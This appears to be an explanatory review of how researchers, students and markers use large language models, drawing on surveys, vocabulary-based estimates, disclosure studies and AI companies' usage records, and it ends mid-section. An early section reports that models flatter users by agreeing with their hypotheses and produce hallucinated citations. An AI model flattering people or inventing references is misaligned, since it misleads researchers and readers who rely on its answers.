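# Large language models in literature review, hypothesis formation and student assessment: how widely they are used and what this does to knowledge

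## How use is measured and when it matters

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used models to find and summarise papers, propose hypotheses, write code and polish prose. Students use them for coursework, and some teachers use them to mark it.

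The number of people who use large language models for these tasks is weak evidence of whether that use changes what anyone ends up believing, publishing or certifying.

### What a model does when it answers

*From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes the training text of a large language model as a massive portion of the web plus books, computer code and academic papers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well. To answer a request, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats.

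No step in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. A false sentence can be as probable as a true one of the same form, particularly in niche fields with little training text. This is why models produce hallucinated references, which are citations with a believable author, title and journal to works that do not exist. The training text also ends at a cutoff date. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, so its training text covered none of the ten months in between.

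Fluency makes these errors hard to see. Marinov (2026), in *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research*, points out that asking a second model is not verification, because models with overlapping training text can make the same mistake. Asking a model what it thinks of one's own hypothesis is worse, because models tend to agree with the person asking, and a researcher may then count the agreement as extra evidence. Marinov cites two experiments with 1,604 participants in which flattering answers earned higher ratings and left people more certain that they had been right.

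Retrieval is the main technical remedy. Before the model answers, software searches a database or the web for documents and adds passages from them to the request. The sources are then real, can be newer than the training cutoff, and are available for a reader to open. But the search can miss the paper that matters, and the model can misreport a passage or cite a real paper for something it does not support. Supplied text can also make the model get wrong what it would otherwise have got right. In a 2025 test that Marinov describes, models failed in more than 60 per cent of cases to use scientific knowledge they had already shown.

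### From reading to marking

Academic work follows a rough sequence. A researcher reads, settles on a hypothesis, gathers and analyses data, writes a paper and sends it to a journal, where editors and referees judge it. If they accept it, other people cite it, and some of it reaches textbooks and lectures. Teachers then set assignments on it, mark them and award grades, which employers and graduate schools rely on.

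Researchers now use language models at nearly every stage of their work. Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Discovery*, reviewed 151 papers and found models used to frame questions, summarise literature, code, analyse data, draft, and comment on manuscripts. In teaching, a student may use a model to write their work, and a marker may separately use one to grade it.

The stage of research at which a model is used matters a good deal. If the model leaves an important paper out of a literature summary, that gap can shape the hypothesis, the experiment and the conclusion, and no later stage is designed to check for it. A clumsy sentence written by the model in the final draft does much less damage.

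### Counting users

The easiest way to measure use is to ask people whether they use AI, but they may not want to admit it. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 214 university teachers, avoided direct questions because they invite socially acceptable answers, especially where an institution has not settled its policy. People also misjudge their own behavior. In the experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants chose AI help on simple tasks significantly more often than people predicted they would.

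The statements some authors include in their papers to disclose AI use are also self-reports, and whether they appear depends heavily on who asks for them. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 3.7 per cent of engineering articles from 2025, concentrated at a single publisher, and treats the figure as a lower bound. Statements can also be boilerplate. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found identical text in 95 submissions to one machine-learning conference.

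Researchers who distrust self-reports can look for words that became much more common in published papers after 2022, most notoriously "delve". But a word's frequency can become a less reliable measure of AI use over time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through about 2.5 million papers and found that "delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. It is more likely that developers changed the models and writers learned to delete the word than that scientists were giving up on AI.

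Software detectors do something similar with whole passages, and they err in both directions. The detector in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) flagged up to 2.2 per cent of a month's articles from before language models were popular, and only 40 per cent of the papers that declared using a model, though some of those may have used it very lightly. A deeper problem is that detectors examine only prose, so they miss uses such as cleaning a dataset. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared disclosures with detector results in economics working papers. The detector flagged about one in seven of the papers that disclosed using AI, and only about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed any use. Roughly four in five of the disclosures that gave enough detail reported coding, data work, search, analysis or derivation.

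Usage records are logs of what people asked a model, so they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But private companies collect and control most of them, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes, and each company sees only the use of its own product and must guess who is typing. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts users by the topic of their messages, so it groups a student revising for a physics exam with a physicist. The log also usually ends with the model's answer, so it cannot show whether the user pasted the answer into a paper, corrected it or ignored it.

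*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of AI use, though among paid study participants and not researchers. The study surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for studies. Of those asked directly, 11.3 per cent said they had used AI to help complete a study. Other workers took a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it estimates how many people it applies to. This method gave an estimate of 14.2 per cent, but the difference from the direct question was not statistically significant.

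Sehgal and colleagues then matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to the studies those workers had completed, and found that 68.4 per cent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Every donor used ChatGPT weekly, compared with only about 63 per cent of the survey sample. If the survey's weekly users behaved like the donors, about 43 per cent of the whole sample would have used it on a study, roughly three times what the list experiment found. This estimate is rough because donors may be unusual, but the gap suggests that many workers did not report their use.

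But AI help appeared in only 1 per cent of the 712,930 submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of those cases. A report could therefore accurately put AI use in online studies at 11, 68 or 1 per cent, depending on the measure. The 1 per cent figure is the relevant one for judging data quality.

### Adoption scale and epistemic significance

Adoption scale is how many people use a model for a task, how often, or in how many documents. Epistemic significance is how much a use changes what people come to believe, publish or certify, for better or worse. A crude way to estimate it is to multiply three quantities:

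significance = share of work touched × chance that the model's output alters a claim someone relies on × chance that the change survives checking

In an invented example, a field publishes 10,000 papers a year. Researchers have a model copy-edit 60 per cent of the papers, and let a model choose which hypothesis to test in 2 per cent. All the numbers in the table are made up.

| Use | Papers touched | Chance of altering a relied-on claim | Chance the change survives checking | Papers with a lasting change |
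|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-editing | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30% | 9 |
| Choosing the hypothesis | 200 | 50% | 60% | 60 |

Language models are used for copy-editing thirty times as often as for choosing a hypothesis, but copy-editing matters less than a sixth as much. Most edits don't change a paper's claims, and when one turns "may cause" into "causes", an author or referee has a fair chance of noticing. The choice of hypothesis determines what the paper is about. Referees can check whether a team tested its hypothesis properly, but nobody reviews the hypothesis it would have tested without the model.

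The two uses would rank equally if copy-editing altered a relied-on claim in one paper out of thirty instead of one in two hundred. The ranking also assumes that copy-editing means only polishing the prose of a settled result, which Fourie distinguishes from delegating the first formulation of the argument. Fourie's data suggest that the kind of use matters. Papers that disclose AI help with coding, data work or analysis credit 0.68 more named research assistants than other papers by the same economist, while papers that disclose only writing help show no such difference. This is a correlation among authors who chose to disclose, but it fits the idea that operational help, unlike help with prose, goes with a change in the project.

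The product measures how much changes, not whether the change is an improvement. Epistemic risk is the chance that a use makes beliefs, publications or certificates less reliable or harder to check. The resulting errors can go in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10 per cent of submissions shrinks a measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which help on 4.4 per cent inflates an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

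The multiplication also treats each paper separately, so it leaves out effects across papers. If one model nudges two hundred teams towards the same kind of hypothesis, the field may be worse off even if every one of their papers is fine.

### Illusions of understanding

That possibility is central to the best-known philosophical worry about AI in research. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, an essay in *Nature*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools could leave scientists producing more and understanding less. They use "AI" to mean prediction software as well as LLMs.

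Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools appeal to scientists, who are short of time and biased, because the tools could read the literature for them, stand in for human participants, analyse more data than a person could, and judge manuscripts impartially. People already depend on what others know, and experiments show that they extend similar trust to machines, especially for tasks that seem objective or difficult. They also confuse having access to an explanation with understanding it themselves. Participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, though they had no basis for doing so. A researcher with a good AI tool may therefore overestimate how deeply they understand their subject, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory depth.

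Across whole fields, cheap and productive methods spread, and so do the questions that suit them. When social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because they are easy to run there. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to favour quantitative, predictive questions in the same way, and to replace people of varied backgrounds with a tool that carries its makers' outlook. They call the result a scientific monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. Scientists in a monoculture may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test, or may mistake the tool's outlook for neutrality. Messeri and Crockett think more accurate models would not fix this, and more convincing ones might make it worse. They regard some uses as low-risk, such as writing routine emails or code that the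 user could have written unaided.

To support the claim about individuals, an experiment has to measure both how much people think they understand and how much they actually do. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) measured both in 85 participants in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. Of the designs tested, a standard chatbot produced the lowest measured learning, though its users had a strong sense of understanding. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains, so design seems to matter more than Messeri and Crockett allow. People can also trust AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

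The claim about fields needs evidence that research narrows as AI spreads, and that the narrowing does harm. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI systems generate 219,655 research ideas and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. This is suggestive, but it describes what the systems propose before scientists have discarded the dull ideas. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that in most fields the five most common topics account for a share 20 percentage points larger among works that use AI than among other works. However, those works use AI as a research method, and they may cluster because some topics have suitable data. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes AI as a research method, which can widen the search, from AI as a general writing tool, which can make familiar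 framings easier to repeat.

Bekkerman and colleagues supply the strongest empirical reply. They measured topic diversity for each year from 2015 to 2025 as the average distance between the vocabularies of randomly paired papers. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell almost in a straight line in computer science, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and if anything slowed slightly after 2021. The health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and author roles. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the range of topics, but weaker evidence about ways of thinking, since two papers can share no technical terms and still approach their problems identically.

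If narrowing does come, it might not be bad. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated communities of 100 researchers, each with a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. An AI tool could advise on ten of them, and it gave everyone the settings of whoever was currently doing best. This reduced diversity by 25 per cent on average. When the ten choices hardly depended on the other ten, moderate use still improved results, because the community converged on something good. When they depended more on the others, the advice helped little at best, and heavy use did harm. Advice fitted to each researcher's own situation helped under a much wider range of conditions, but the simulated adviser knew exactly which single change would help most, which would be hard for a real one to know.

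*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding*, a reply to a different article on the same theme, objects on philosophical grounds that critics mistake the limits of individuals for failures of a whole system. Science spreads understanding across many people, so one scientist's overconfidence need not become everyone's error. This is a fair answer to the worry about illusions of depth, but a weaker one to the worry about monoculture, which is that those many people will start to think alike. Before ChatGPT appeared, Krenn and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, arguing that computers can turn up insights that people then develop into real understanding. Such insights and the harms critics fear could both occur, even in the same laboratory. For now, experiments give reasonable support for the illusion in individuals,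 while the monoculture remains a plausible forecast that published papers do not yet support.

### What a grade supports

In education, people usually rely on grades, and specialists in educational measurement use the term "assessment validity" for how well a grade supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the standard account in a 1989 handbook chapter, "Validity", which treats validity as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Validity is therefore a property of the conclusion rather than the test. A mark of 70 on a take-home statistics essay may be strong evidence that the essay meets the marking criteria but weak evidence that the student can analyse data alone.

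Messick described two ways a test can mismeasure an ability. It can cover too little of the ability, or its scores can vary with something irrelevant, as when slow readers do badly on a mathematics exam full of long word problems.

Michael Kane, another measurement specialist, turned this into a procedure, set out most fully in his 2013 article "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores". The evaluator writes down each step from the student's performance to the decision, then asks what supports it. First, a marker turns the performance into a score. The score is taken to show how the student would do on similar tasks, and that is taken to show what the student can do outside the exam. Finally, somebody acts on it by awarding a degree or offering a job. Each step needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one cannot make up for a gap in another. Using a model to mark the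 essay affects the step from performance to score, but using one to write it undermines the more basic assumption that the performance was the student's.

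## Surveys of researchers and traces of AI in published papers

In a survey published in September 2026, Oxford University Press asked researchers how often they use AI tools in their academic research. Among those in science, technology and medicine, 35 per cent answered frequently, 32 per cent sometimes, 19 per cent rarely and 15 per cent never, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). A journalist could accurately report either that 85 per cent of them use AI or that 35 per cent use it frequently. Much of the disagreement between published surveys comes from similar choices about which figure to report.

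### Ever, often and weekly

The highest figures come from counting any use at all. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Research Tools*, emailed 107,346 authors listed on Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and analysed 816 responses, most of them from January 2024. They asked how often each person used language models for six kinds of research task, and 81 per cent had used one for at least one kind. But only 49 per cent used a model at least occasionally for the most common task, looking for information.

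For *Is generative AI reshaping academic practices worldwide?* (2026), Mohammadi, Thelwall and colleagues surveyed publishing academics in 20 countries in the first three months of 2024. They asked how often respondents used "Chat GPT or other generative AI tools" for academic purposes. About 72 per cent had used them, but only 55 per cent did so at least monthly.

Survey reports don't always make clear whom a percentage describes. Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, covers a survey of about 1,200 scientists by the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow. It reports that 85 per cent of scientists use AI, and that 68 per cent use generative services at least weekly and 32 per cent less often. The last two figures add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for the 15 per cent who don't use AI,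 so they must be shares of users. Of all the scientists, about 57 per cent use these services at least weekly, including about 29 per cent who use them daily.

The largest recent survey appears in a white paper by Springer Nature, Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science. 冯 (2026), in *青年科学家引领“AI先行”科研发现*, reports that nearly half of the more than 10,400 respondents often use AI to gather information and to edit. Two smaller surveys date from 2025. Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering*, received responses from 457 authors who had published in leading software engineering venues. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, describe a survey that Springer Nature and a communications firm conducted of 1,017 researchers.

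| Survey | Responses | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 816 | November 2023 to April 2024 | Any use in research | 81% |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | about 1,700 | January to March 2024 | Academic use at least monthly | 55% |
| Trinkenreich and colleagues | 457 | June to September 2025 | Any use in research | 74% |
| Trivedi and colleagues | 1,017 | 2025 | Frequent or occasional use | 69% |
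| Higher School of Economics, via Российская газета | about 1,200 | published July 2026 | Any use | 85% |
| Springer Nature and Fudan, via 冯 | over 10,400 | published July 2026 | Frequent use to gather information and edit | nearly 50% |
| Oxford University Press, via Research Agenda | 2,201 across all fields | published September 2026 | Frequent use, in science, technology and medicine | 35% |

The table does not show a trend. For instance, the first and third rows do not show that use fell between 2024 and 2025. The software engineering figure is 339 people out of 457, but the researchers could place only 412 of those people in a usage group, and 339 out of 412 is 82 per cent. Few of the people invited to these surveys respond, too. Only about 1.6 per cent of the people Liao and colleagues emailed clicked through to the questionnaire, and 4.3 per cent of those Mohammadi and colleagues reached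 completed theirs. People with strong feelings about AI are probably more likely to reply, but they could be enthusiasts or opponents.

Survey results also depend on what counts as an AI tool. In an earlier Oxford University Press survey, from 2024, 76 per cent of more than 2,300 researchers said they used some form of AI tool, and machine translation was among the most popular. Times Higher Education's *'Use of AI in research widespread but distrust still high'* (2024) restated this as three-quarters of researchers "routinely" using artificial intelligence.

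### Literature, hypotheses and editing

In surveys that ask about separate tasks, finding literature and editing text are usually the most common uses of AI. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in the 2026 Oxford survey, 55 per cent of researchers used AI to discover existing research, 46 per cent to summarise it and 45 per cent to edit their write-up. The Russian scientists also used AI mostly to search for information, work with literature and translate their papers out of Russian.

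The use of AI to work on hypotheses is harder to measure, partly because surveys seldom give it its own category. The closest option in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues was support for or against a viewpoint, which respondents chose less than half as often as help with literature reviews. Trinkenreich and colleagues asked people to describe their use in their own words and identified 243 uses in the answers. Writing and reporting made up 39 per cent, data analysis 24 per cent and "idea generation" 21 per cent. The last category includes finding and summarising papers as well as proposing hypotheses, so hypotheses alone must account for less than 21 per cent. One respondent used AI "not for initial brainstorming, but to refine ideas", a distinction that a questionnaire with a single category for ideas would not record.

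Fear of errors does not fully explain why researchers hold back from using models for ideas. Liao and colleagues asked researchers to imagine models that never hallucinate and always credit their sources, then to rate how acceptable each of six uses would be, from 1 to 5. Ideas and framing averaged 2.9, the lowest of the six, while editing and information seeking both scored at least 3.4. So at least some researchers thought they should form the idea themselves, however good the model was. Those answers are nearly three years old, and attitudes may have softened since.

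### Seniority, field, gender and language

Younger and more junior researchers use AI more in every survey that reports the comparison. In the Springer Nature and Fudan white paper, about 48 per cent of early-career researchers often used AI to gather information or edit papers, compared with 34 per cent of senior researchers. Among software engineering researchers, 86 per cent of those early in their careers used it for research, compared with 66 per cent of those late in their careers. In Russia, about 90 per cent of scientists up to the age of 44 used AI, compared with 71 per cent of those aged 70 or over. Junior members of a team often do the reading and write the first draft, so a senior author may vouch for a paper without knowing which parts involved AI.

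Gender differences are smaller. Mohammadi and colleagues found that women were 10 per cent less likely than men to use generative AI for research daily or weekly. In the software engineering survey, 73 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men used it for research, but only 63 respondents identified as women, so this comparison is uncertain.

Liao and colleagues found that researchers whose first language is not English used models significantly more for editing, but not for drafting or any other task. This fits the idea that they want help with English more than with research. Non-White researchers reported more frequent use across all six tasks, but those in the sample also tended to have fewer years of experience, and the comparison by race does not adjust for this.

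The surveys differ on which fields use AI most and on whether the humanities lag behind. In the Oxford survey, 35 per cent of researchers in the arts and humanities never used AI tools, more than twice the share in science, technology and medicine. Russian humanities scholars were also less likely than most to use generative AI, and only 4 per cent used it for code, compared with 32 per cent of natural scientists. But Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that the humanities did not seem to be behind. Social scientists had the highest use in both the Russian and Mohammadi surveys, but in the Oxford survey they looked almost the same as natural scientists.

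### Estimating AI use from vocabulary

The other evidence of use comes from the papers themselves, where words such as "delve" suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, compared how often words appeared in 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, with how often they would be expected to appear. They borrowed this method from studies that estimated the toll of the Covid pandemic by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected in a normal year.

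For each word, they drew a straight line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024 to estimate the share of abstracts that would have contained the word if nothing had changed. The actual share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than this estimate. If language models are responsible for the excess, at least 4.5 per cent of abstracts were written or edited with one.

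Vocabulary can change for other reasons, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the analysis for earlier years. They found that the pandemic had also produced a surge of new words, but almost all of them were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The surge of 2024 consisted almost entirely of style words, mostly verbs, which no new disease or discovery explains. "Delves", for example, was 28 times as frequent as expected.

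Counting only abstracts that contain "potential" misses most of the edited ones. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer style words and found an excess of 11 percentage points. Ten common words not on that list gave almost the same result. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) notes that the journal version of the study raised the minimum estimate for 2024 to 13.5 per cent.

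In a study that forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues treated the literature as a mixture of human and model-modified text, and estimated what proportions of the two would best reproduce the word frequencies in 1,121,912 papers. The estimated share of model-modified text grew most and fastest in computer science, and much less in mathematics. This method needs a sample of model-written text. The team behind *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) got one by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and then compared the two versions. But scientists use many models and give them many instructions, so the estimate depends on the researchers' guess about both. Two teams that applied this method to computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates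 of 18 and 35 per cent.

The newest estimate avoids that guess and tries to do better than a minimum. It comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who analysed the full text of 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers. They start from an equation for the share of papers that contain a given word:

observed share = (1 − β) × human share + β × model share

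Here β is the proportion of papers that a model helped to write, the human share is how often the word appears in papers written without one, and the model share is how often it appears in the rest. Rearranging gives:

β = (observed share − human share) ÷ (model share − human share)

The observed share comes from counting, and the human share from extending the 2018 to 2022 trend. The model share is unknown, but setting it to its maximum of 100 per cent gives the lowest possible β. In December 2025, for example, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", while the old trend predicted 33 per cent. Dividing the gap of 17 percentage points by the 67 per cent of abstracts that would have lacked the word raises the minimum β from 17 to 25 per cent.

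That minimum would equal the true figure if every abstract edited by a model contained "these". No single word is that common, but a long list of words might bring the minimum close to the true figure, because nearly every edited text will contain at least one of them. If the list is too long, nearly every human text will contain one as well, and the calculation becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues tried lists of different lengths, discarded the unstable results and kept the highest remaining estimate, which was 77 per cent of full papers for 2025 as a whole and 89 per cent for December.

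Much of the difference between the 13.5 per cent for 2024 and the later 89 per cent comes from the method and the material. The new calculation gives 31 per cent for abstracts from 2024. Its estimate for abstracts rises to 68 per cent by December 2025, which is a real and rapid increase if the method is sound. The difference between 68 and 89 per cent comes from looking at whole papers, where a model has more places to leave a trace.

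The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed share of human-written papers that contain a marker word. Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true proportion of papers written with language models to within two percentage points in a simulation, but there they knew the human share exactly. In reality, people who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, and others may avoid words that now look suspicious. In 2025, 95 per cent of papers contained a word from the list that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries. Their estimate that 68 per cent of papers involved language models implies that about 84 per cent would have contained such a word without them. If human writers had picked up more of these words and the right figure were 90 per cent, the estimate would drop to 50 per cent. That would still be a great many papers, but the second digit of the "89 per cent" figure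 is not very reliable.

Marker words other than "delve" have also become less common. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall (2026) tracked 80 terms across 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI and found that some declined from 2024 to 2025 while others kept rising.

An estimate of 89 per cent of papers can also coexist with a much lower figure for people, because a paper counts if even one of its authors used a model. If each of a paper's five authors had an independent 35 per cent chance of running some of the text through a model, 88 per cent of such papers would contain some model-edited text. This is only an illustration, since real co-authors are not independent and many write nothing.

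Surveys and traces in published papers sometimes conflict more seriously. Academics in China reported some of the lowest use in the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, yet Holzwarth and colleagues put Chinese papers at 82 per cent in 2025, second only to South Korea among the large producers. The year or more between the two measurements must explain part of the difference. The survey question also named ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, so some users of Chinese models may have answered no. Holzwarth and colleagues put British papers at only 28 per cent. Papers from mostly English-speaking countries averaged 37 per cent and those from elsewhere 72 per cent, which agrees with what Liao and colleagues found about editing. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may also be better at deleting words that sound wrong, in which case the true difference is smaller.

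### What vocabulary cannot show

The method counts a paper with one edited paragraph the same as a paper that a model wrote entirely. To find where in papers models were used, Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word passages from each section. In December 2025 they estimated that a model had written or edited 68 per cent of passages from discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32 per cent from methods sections. An edit to the discussion is more likely to change what a paper claims, but word counts cannot show whether a model supplied an interpretation or only corrected its grammar.

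Counts of marker words cannot detect AI used for reading and thinking. If a researcher asks a model for relevant papers, accepts its suggestion for a hypothesis and then writes everything by hand, the paper counts as free of AI. Mathematics shows how much AI use these counts could miss. It ranked low in the estimates by Liang and colleagues, which ran to September 2024. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read every new preprint posted in one week in two branches of mathematics. Of the 152 preprints, 53 declared the use of AI for the mathematics itself, and only eight declared it just for language, typesetting or figures. Mathematicians surely used AI more in 2026 than in 2024, so the two results do not contradict each other, but De Bie would have learned very little about the 53 from a count of marker words.

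### The disclosure gap

The mathematicians in De Bie's study were unusually open about using AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1 per cent. The rate was rising, but had reached only 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that roughly 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it.

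Journal policies seem to have had little effect on AI-assisted writing so far. About 70 per cent of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had a policy on AI, which nearly always required disclosure, and AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in those journals as in the others. But He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not compare the same journal before and after. Some of the policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

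De Bie notes that many journals do not require authors to mention help with language, so some papers that don't disclose AI use break no rule. He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, which readers may never see. This may help explain why researchers say they disclose AI use far more often than their papers suggest. In the survey that Trivedi and colleagues describe, 39 per cent said they always disclose their use of AI, rising to 70 per cent in medicine, and a third said they never had.

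He and Bu suggested that authors were unsure of the rules or afraid of how editors and reviewers would react, but they had no data on motives. Heaton reports that in the Oxford survey, 74 per cent of researchers were unclear about what they should disclose, and 44 per cent worried that disclosure would harm how others see their work. One respondent, not knowing what to declare, tended to "make sure my AI use is undetectable". Only 36 per cent kept records of their AI use, so many of the others would struggle to describe it accurately even if they wanted to. Among researchers who had published an article in the past year, 42 per cent said the journal had asked them about AI and 40 per cent said it had not.

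Authors also have incentives not to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure brings them some risk and paperwork, mostly benefits readers, and makes them look like exceptions as long as few others disclose. Nearly half of journal authors fail to acknowledge the extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). This share is far lower than He and Bu's ratio would suggest, though people who hide their use from readers may also hide it from a survey.

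### What hidden use costs the reader

Readers of a paper cannot repeat all of the work, so they decide what to check partly from how the authors did it. If a model summarised the earlier literature, a careful reader would look up the most important papers and check what the summary left out. If a model sorted interview transcripts into themes, the reader would want to know which model it was and how often a person agreed with it. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, therefore asks authors to name AI tools in the methods section, as they would any other instrument. Without that information, readers may trust a step that needed checking, or waste time checking one that a person did by hand.

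Authors may well have checked the AI output themselves. In the Oxford survey, 80 per cent said they always cross-check it. But a reader who does not know that a model was involved cannot tell whether a particular author is one of them.

Readers can no longer tell whether a paper that doesn't mention AI was produced without it. Of De Bie's 152 preprints, 85 carried no statement about AI, and only six said that their authors had used none. De Bie wrote to all the papers' authors, about 300 people, and several promised to add a statement, though some refused to name the model they had used.

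Springer has told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that by the end of 2026 it will require a statement on AI use with every new submission. More authors should then disclose their use of AI, but their statements may not be informative. If most papers now involve a model somewhere, readers learn almost nothing from "we used AI". De Bie wants authors to say which model they used, for which theorem and in what role. Even "proofreading" is ambiguous in mathematics, where it can mean checking the spelling or checking the proof.

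## What AI companies' records show about scientists' use

When authors disclose only that they "used AI", the company that runs the model may have a much fuller record of what they asked it to do. Three analyses of such records appeared in autumn 2026. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's Gemini and was a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers the company's own model, Claude. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers ChatGPT, and all three authors work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. Like other usage records, these contain more information about what scientists ask models to do than about what happens to the answers.

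### Whose requests the companies counted

| Study | Records | Whose they are |
|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues | About 15 million Gemini interactions, before filtering | People whose requests look like scientific work |
| Anthropic | 207,049 Claude sessions | People whose sessions Anthropic classed as research |
| Liao, Shan and Chatterji | Over 580,000 ChatGPT messages | 1,819 scientists enrolled in a free plan |

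A session can contain dozens of messages, so the totals cannot be compared directly.

OpenAI knew the most about its users. In January 2026 it reported that nearly 1.3 million people a week discussed advanced topics in hard science with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), but that count included students. The 1,819 people in its later study, *Science at the Frontier*, had all joined a plan for academic researchers. OpenAI offered the plan only at "selected academic institutions", according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, and people who sign up for free AI tools are already interested in using them. OpenAI's summary page for the study is headlined "68% of scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas", but the figure covers only the scientists in the sample, and the share among all scientists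 is probably lower.

Google had no list of scientists, so Codreanu and colleagues had to infer who was doing science. They started with 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the AI mode of Google's search engine, and the interface through which other software calls the model. A classifier removed requests that were unrelated to work or looked educational. A filter then kept requests associated with occupations in which research is concentrated. Because those occupations also include many people who are not scientists, a last classifier picked out the scientific work, using a definition based on the OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard international guide to what counts as research. The number of scientific interactions is therefore smaller than 15 million.

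Anthropic's sample combines 128,914 sessions in Claude's chat and office-work tools with 78,135 in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report. Including Claude Code gives coding a large place in the sample, whatever scientists were using it for.

All three companies were also studying their own products. Google's study has several university co-authors, but Google and DeepMind staff led it. Anthropic has acknowledged that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a pilot, it let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude's usage data with the same privacy-preserving tool its staff use. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but they still depend on the company for the data.

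### Everyday work and hard problems

In the ChatGPT records, reading and learning made up 28 per cent of the average scientist's scientific messages, and writing and communication 27 per cent, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (孙, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the OpenAI study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji calculated the shares for each scientist and then averaged them. A programmer who sent 5,000 messages therefore counts the same as a biologist who sent 50, so a few very heavy users cannot dominate the result.

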